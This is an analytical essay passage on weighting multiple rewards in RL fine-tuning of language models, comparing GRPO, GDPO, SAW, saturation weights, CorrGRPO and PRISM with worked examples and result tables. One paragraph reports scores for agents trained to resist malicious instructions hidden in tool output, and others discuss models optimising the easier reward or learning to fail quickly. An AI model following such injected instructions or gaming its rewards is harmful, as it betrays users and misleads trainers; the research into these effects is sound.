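For a fixed number of options, this is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence requires equal variances. A second argument draws on voting theory and concerns how much the outcome would improve, by a theory's own standards, if that theory's probability increased by a tiny amount. Variance normalisation is the only method that makes this improvement equal for all theories while using the same units to measure it and to make the choice.

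They reject the obvious alternative, which is to give every theory the same range from worst to best option, using the case of Sophie. She is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% sure of a theory that forbids all lies. With equal ranges, one lie is as bad under the second theory as the ten billion lives of agony are under the first. Sophie would then have to tell the truth to a murderer looking for her family.

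One objection to equalizing variances is that some theories, and some goals, really have more at stake. It isn't unfair for a theory with little at stake to be outweighed, and the three authors disagree about whether giving theories equal influence has any bearing on how they actually compare. For a designer of rewards, this objection seems decisive whenever the stakes are known. If answers to a cooking question differ slightly in harmlessness and greatly in helpfulness, equal variances would make the slight differences count as much as the great ones.

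The result also depends on how one measures distance. The formula above uses ordinary straight-line distance. Summing the absolute differences instead leads to equal average deviations from the median, and taking only the largest difference leads back to equal ranges. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find straight-line distance the most natural, but they don't claim this settles which measure to use.

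Rescaling also requires choosing which options to include. If one rescales separately for each decision, the choices can cycle. With only two options, every theory that ranks one above the other gets the same gap between them, so the decision becomes a majority vote weighted by each theory's probability, and majority votes among three options can cycle, as with Welsch's three years. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to rescale once, over all the decisions a person might face. This also allows some decisions to matter more than others under a given theory, but it requires a probability for every possible option, and nobody can list all the options.

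*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post by someone who worked on the problem with them, adds that copies of an option change the result. Suppose answer X scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for brevity, Y scores 0 and 6, and Z scores 0 on both. Dividing each kind of score by its standard deviation gives X and Y the same total, 2.12. If the list contains a second copy of X, X's total falls to 2.00 and Y's rises to 2.31, so Y wins. Copies don't affect the range, and the post concludes that scaling scores to equal ranges has the best formal properties, despite cases like Sophie's. One commenter defends variance because it is easier to estimate from a sample than the extremes are. For rewards, the sample usually comes from the model being trained, and a model that has learned to prefer X will fill the sample with copies of X.

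## Do the weights in a summed reward mean what they say during training?

GRPO adds up each answer's weighted rewards and normalises the totals within the group, so it doesn't maximise the weighted sum itself. Normalising keeps the designer's trade-offs between rewards within a group but discards how far apart the totals were. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that this loses too much when a total combines several rewards. They propose normalising each reward separately, then adding the results.

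### Different combinations with the same advantage

Suppose a model writes two answers to each prompt, and two checks each score an answer 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If one answer fails both checks and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. (The software divides by n − 1 when it computes the variance. Dividing by n would give −1 and 1.) If the other answer passes both checks instead, the totals are 0 and 2 but the advantages are the same, so passing the second check doesn't increase that answer's advantage.

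GRPO with groups of two discards the size of the gap even when there is only one reward, so the number of rewards doesn't cause this.

GDPO, which stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, computes

advantage of answer i = w₁ × (r₁ᵢ − mean of r₁)/(standard deviation of r₁) + w₂ × (r₂ᵢ − mean of r₂)/(standard deviation of r₂) + …

It then divides all the advantages in a batch of prompts by their common standard deviation, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. The weights have to multiply the normalised values, because normalisation would cancel a weight on the reward itself. Before the batch step, an answer that passes one check now gets 0.71 and an answer that passes both gets 1.41, each against an answer that fails both.

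With two equally weighted rewards, GDPO also learns nothing from a group in which every total is the same, although Liu and colleagues say it can learn from some such groups. In their example, three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on the first check and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. The second list is one minus the first, so its normalised values are the negatives of the first list's, and the two cancel.

The first experiment was on tool calling, where a model must call the right software functions with the right arguments in a set format. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. The table shows averages over five training runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with groups of four answers.

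| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO on the sum | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO on the sum, without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO led GRPO by 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

The third row doesn't fit well with the explanation that identical advantages hold GRPO back. When only the mean is subtracted, totals of 0 and 1 get different advantages from totals of 0 and 2, yet the model never learned the format. The ranges of the rewards are a more likely cause. Two answers can differ by 6 points in correctness but by only 1 in format. When GRPO divides by the spread, a group whose answers differ only in format produces updates as large as any other group's. Without the division, those updates are small compared with those from groups that differ in correctness. GDPO gives format and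 correctness equal weight in every group where both vary, so it may do better because it effectively gives format more weight. A summed reward with a larger weight on format would have tested this, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Are more distinct advantages more faithful?

Liu and colleagues count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO can produce more, and the gap grows with the number of answers or rewards. But the count is a poor measure of quality because it doesn't show whether the distinctions match the trade-offs the designer chose. Adding random noise to every advantage would raise the count further.

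In a related argument, *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to describe images, proves that GRPO can't distinguish between answers with the same total reward when the competing answers are fixed. The paper presents this as a defect. But a designer who adds two rewards with equal weights has declared that a point of one makes up for a point of the other, so answers with equal totals should tie.

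GDPO can break such ties by a rule that nobody chose. If one of four answers passes only the first check, two pass only the second, and the last fails both, GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.58. GDPO, before its batch step, gives 0.73 to the answer that passed the first check and 0.42 to the two that passed the second, because fewer answers passed the first check.

Normalising each reward separately can even reverse the order of two answers. Suppose three equally weighted rewards give one answer 10, 0 and 0 and another 0, 0.1 and 0.1. The totals are 10 and 0.2, so the sum favours the first answer. Normalising each reward across the two answers, with a standard deviation that divides by n, gives the first answer 1, −1 and −1 and the second −1, 1 and 1. Their advantages are then −1 and 1, which favours the second answer. In a group of two, any difference in a reward counts the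 same whatever its size, so GDPO with equal weights amounts to a majority vote among the rewards. Such votes can cycle, as they did with Welsch's three years of pollution.

In groups of any size, GDPO multiplies a raw point of a reward by its weight divided by its standard deviation. The exchange rate between two rewards is therefore

(w₁/σ₁) / (w₂/σ₂)

and it changes from group to group. For a pass/fail reward with pass rate p, σ is small when p is near 0 or 1. If half the answers are correct and 95% are short enough, a point for length counts 2.3 times as much as a point for correctness, even though the designer gave them equal weights. With very large groups, GDPO maximises a weighted sum of arcsin √p over the checks, the function that Davis and Recht derived for GRPO with a single check. A check that the model has nearly mastered can therefore pull harder than one it passes half the time.

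*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can amplify noise. In its example, four answers score almost the same on a reward that the model has nearly mastered, with the first 0.05 below average and the second 0.05 above. On the other reward, the first answer scores clearly higher than the other three, which tie.

| Answer | Mastered reward, normalised | Other reward, normalised | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
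| First | −1.41 | 1.73 | 0.32 |
| Second | 1.41 | −0.58 | 0.84 |
| Third and fourth | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The second answer wins because of a small difference, which the example assumes is noise. That assumption is plausible for a judge's scores but not for a pass/fail check, where each failure is real.

GDPO does solve the problem of units, since counting length in single tokens instead of thousands would leave its advantages unchanged. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord's argument for equal variances also supports it somewhat when nobody can name an exchange rate between the rewards. But they preferred to set one scale for all the decisions a person might face, while GDPO sets a new one for every prompt.

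### A length limit that cost accuracy

Liu and colleagues also trained models on competition maths, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows DeepSeek-R1-7B's results on AIME, a hard American maths competition, and its averages over five problem sets, including AIME. In the runs in the last four rows, the model received the length reward only for correct answers.

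| Training | Length weight | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO | 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO | 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 68.7% |
| GDPO | 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% |
| GDPO | 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 68.6% |
| GRPO, brevity paid only if correct | 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, brevity paid only if correct | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 70.6% |
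| GDPO, brevity paid only if correct | 1 | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% |
| GDPO, brevity paid only if correct | 0.25 | 57.7% | 32.8% | 71.2% |

With a separate length reward, both methods made the model worse at AIME, and halving the length weight barely changed how often the model exceeded the length limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model tends to optimize the easier reward regardless of the reward weights.

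A simpler explanation is that all the weights they tried were very large. With GRPO and equal weights, the share of AIME answers within the limit rose by 83.5 percentage points and accuracy fell by 5.2. Together, these changes raise the weighted sum if the length weight is above 5.2/83.5, or about 0.06, and the lowest weight they tried was 0.25. Averaged over the five sets of problems, accuracy didn't fall, so any positive length weight raises the sum. Even a length weight of 0.5 makes two wrong answers within the limit worth as much as one correct answer beyond it.

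GRPO can also cancel the length weight on the hardest problems. If every answer in a group is wrong, only the length rewards differ, and dividing by their spread removes the weight, as it did for the small prediction bonus in the household tasks. GDPO applies its weights after normalising each group, so a smaller length weight reduces the influence of such groups compared with others in the batch.

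### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Changing what earns the length reward worked better than changing its weight. With a weight of 1, the two schemes give these totals:

| Answer | Separate length reward | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and within the limit | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but over the limit | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but within the limit | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and over the limit | 0 | 0 |

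The only change is that a short wrong answer now gets no reward. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 10% of the time if it stays within the limit and 40% of the time if it doesn't. With a separate length reward of weight w, short answers average 0.1 + w and long ones 0.4, so short answers score higher if w is above 0.3. If only correct answers can get the length reward, short answers average 0.1 × (1 + w), so w must be above 3. On an easy problem, where the success rates are 90% and 95%, short answers score higher under either scheme once w is above about 0.06. The conditional reward thus encourages short answers when they are almost as accurate as long ones, and lets the model think for longer when that makes it much more accurate. It also stops teaching the model to fail quickly, because wrong answers in a group now all score zero, whatever their length.

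In the experiments, the conditional reward raised AIME accuracy but also led to more answers over the limit. Changing the weight also began to have the effect a designer would expect. As the weight fell from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 under GRPO, the share of AIME answers over the limit rose from 29.2% to 38.3%, 43.8% and 51.2%.

GDPO kept more answers within the limit than GRPO did, which is consistent with its exchange rate. If half the answers in a group are correct and an eighth are both correct and short, GDPO gives the length reward about 1.5 times its stated weight. The exchange rate doesn't explain why GDPO was also more accurate. Its lead on AIME was 4.4 points with a length weight of 1 and 0.9 points with a weight of 0.25. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the smaller lead may be chance.

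Ye and colleagues used a conditional reward to keep image descriptions from being too short or too long. Their model earned one reward for accurate statements, one for covering the facts in a reference description, and one for good language. Without a length rule, it wrote very short descriptions, apparently because saying less avoids mistakes. When it could earn the language reward only for descriptions between half and twice the length of the reference, the average length rose from 81 to 203, and a score for correct and complete descriptions rose from 39.0 to 52.0. An upper limit alone, at three times the reference length, left the average length at 80 and the score at 39.4. A penalty proportional to the violation reached a similar score, 52.7, but its descriptions were less than half as long as those from the conditional reward and did worse in head-to-head comparisons.

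### Weights that change during training

Two later methods reduce the influence of rewards that a model has nearly mastered. In SAW, He and colleagues make each weight proportional to the reward's coefficient of variation, its standard deviation divided by its mean across the batch. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, start from GDPO and multiply each weight by

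(1 − s)^γ

where s is how far the batch's average reward has risen from the lowest possible value (0) to the highest (1), and γ sets the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose the designer gives the rewards for correctness and length equal weights, and in every group half of the answers are correct and 95% are short enough. The table shows how many points of correctness one point for length is worth in this case.

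| Method | Value of one length point |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the sum | 1 |
| GDPO | 2.3 |
| GRPO with SAW | 0.23 |
| GDPO with SAW | 0.53 |
| GDPO with saturation weights, γ = 0.75 | 0.41 |

Both adjustments reverse GDPO's tilt towards the easier reward, but neither restores the rate of 1 that the designer asked for.

Wang and colleagues work out when their saturation weights change the sign of an answer's advantage. Suppose an answer has a normalised score of 1.5 for length and −1 for correctness, and the batch averages are 90% of the maximum for length and 40% for correctness. GDPO gives the answer 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 before the batch step. Saturation weights multiply each score by (1 − batch average / maximum)^γ, so the sum becomes 1.5 × 0.1^γ − 0.6^γ. This is zero at γ = ln 1.5 / ln 6 ≈ 0.23 and negative above that. At γ = 0.75 it is −0.41, so training discourages the answer.

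These methods require more of a reward's scale than GDPO does. The coefficient of variation is meaningful only on a ratio scale, because adding a constant changes the mean but not the standard deviation. Suppose a judge's scores average 8 with a standard deviation of 1. On a scale that starts at 0, the coefficient is 1/8. If the judge never gives less than 6 and the designer subtracts 6 from every score, the coefficient is 1/2, and the reward gets four times as much weight relative to the others. He et al. acknowledge this weakness. Saturation weights need correct limits at both ends, because a reward never registers as saturated if no answer can reach its stated maximum.

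When SAW is used with GDPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the standard deviation in SAW's coefficient of variation, provided that spreads within groups match the spread across the batch. Each raw point then counts in inverse proportion to its reward's average. If the rewards are on a ratio scale, these weights can be interpreted as maximising the geometric mean of the average rewards.

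Wang and colleagues compared several methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using a stricter length reward that began to fall at 1,024 tokens and reached zero at 2,048. Accuracy is the average over four sets of maths problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO on the sum | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| GDPO with SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
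| GDPO with saturation weights, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

The GRPO run also had a format reward and a KL penalty, so its low score is weak evidence about summing. The 2.5-point gap between the last two rows is not much larger than the variation between runs, and each figure is an average of only two or three runs. On AIME, the untrained model scored 50.0%, while the best trained model scored 28.3%.

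In another test, the researchers set a random 30% of the length rewards to zero. Training otherwise improved correctness by 10 to 12 points, and this change reduced that gain by 5.9 points for GDPO, 2.3 for SAW and only 2.1 for saturation weights with γ = 0.75. Each configuration was run once.

### Keeping the declared weights

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, leave the weighted sum alone and change only what GRPO divides it by:

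advantage = (total − mean total) / √(sum of the correlations between all pairs of rewards)

The sum counts each pair in both orders and includes each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. The denominator is √2 for two uncorrelated rewards and √4 = 2 for two identical ones, so duplicating a lone reward doesn't double the advantages. The duplicated reward would still count twice relative to any third reward, because the numerator still includes it twice.

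All answers in a group share the same denominator, so CorrGRPO preserves the stated relative weights of the rewards within each group and changes only the size of the group's updates. But it doesn't cancel a change of scale. With a single reward, the denominator is 1 and the method only subtracts the mean, like Dr. GRPO. Multiplying all rewards by 100 multiplies the advantages by 100, which makes any KL penalty relatively weaker.

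The formula can also produce huge advantages. Suppose two checks have weights of 0.6 and 0.3, half the answers pass only the first, and the other half pass only the second. The correlations then add up to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. The published code adds a millionth before taking the square root, so the denominator is 0.001 and the advantages are −150 and 150, compared with about −1 and 1 under GRPO.

In code generation with seven rewards, CorrGRPO solved more problems on average than GRPO and GDPO at all four model sizes. At 7 billion parameters, CorrGRPO averaged 51.5%, compared with 47.3% for GRPO and 48.9% for GDPO. Using CorrGRPO's denominator in GDPO's final batch step lowered GDPO's average slightly, to 48.2%.

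A larger difference appeared when agents had to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the tools' output. A combined score for both goals rose from 60.1% with GRPO to 89.6% with CorrGRPO for a 3-billion-parameter model, but fell from 80.3% to 79.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model. GRPO and CorrGRPO rank the answers in each group identically, so the gain must come from the sizes of the updates or from chance, not from better trade-offs within groups. The test had only 21 cases without an attack, and the smaller model completed 11 of them after training with GRPO and 20 after training with CorrGRPO.

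### One policy for each reward

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) postpones the choice of weights until after training. Its method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and another that represents failure on any of them. The policies share one language model and differ in a short learned prefix. To generate text, PRISM adds up the policies' scores for each possible next token, with a positive weight for each reward's policy and a negative weight for the failure policy.

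The justification comes from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If we ignore the failure policy, multiplying several such policies, each raised to the power of its weight, gives the best policy for the weighted sum of their rewards. The weights would then mean the same as in a summed reward, including the dependence on units. But the formula applies to whole answers, while PRISM combines probabilities one token at a time, which generally gives a different distribution. PRISM also trains each policy on normalised advantages, which removes the units.

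The weights can still be useful as controls. In a tool-calling test with three rewards, the researchers gave one policy a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Correctness, format compliance and reasoning length were each highest when the matching policy had the larger weight.

PRISM scored highest overall on science questions, but its largest lead came mostly from following the required format. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on the harder set of questions, 81% of PRISM's answers followed the format, compared with 26% of GDPO's. Accuracy was closer, at 33% for PRISM and 28% for GDPO.

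The same paper found that adding format and length rewards clearly reduced GDPO's correctness on tool calling. GRPO applied to the summed reward kept its correctness fairly stable but learned the other two goals less well. This fits GDPO's weighting, since with equal weights a third normalised reward reduces the correctness reward's share of the total weight from half to a third, however small the new reward's range.

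### Conflicting comparisons of GRPO and GDPO

The published comparisons don't show a consistent winner.

| Task and source | Model size | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Liu and colleagues | 1.5B | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Tool calling, He and colleagues | 1.5B | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| Tool calling, He and colleagues | 3B | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| Code, Hu and colleagues | 1.5B | 35.6 | 35.4 |
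| Code, Hu and colleagues | 7B | 47.3 | 48.9 |
| Science questions, Liang and colleagues | 3B | 68.7 | 68.0 |
| Image descriptions, Ye and colleagues | 3B | 38.0 | 52.0 |

Only the last row shows a large gap. In that row, GRPO on the sum left the model with a worse score than the 43.3 it had before training, and its descriptions became shorter. Shorter descriptions contain fewer mistakes, so the sum may simply have given the accuracy of statements too much influence, and a different weight could have corrected that.

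Most of these comparisons use a single set of weights for the sum, so they can't separate the benefit of normalising each reward from the benefit of better weights. Liu and colleagues did vary the weight in their maths experiments. GRPO on the sum, with a separate length reward weighted 0.25, and GDPO, with that reward weighted 1, both reached an average accuracy of 68.8%, but GRPO exceeded the length limit in 2.1% of its answers, compared with 0.2% for GDPO.
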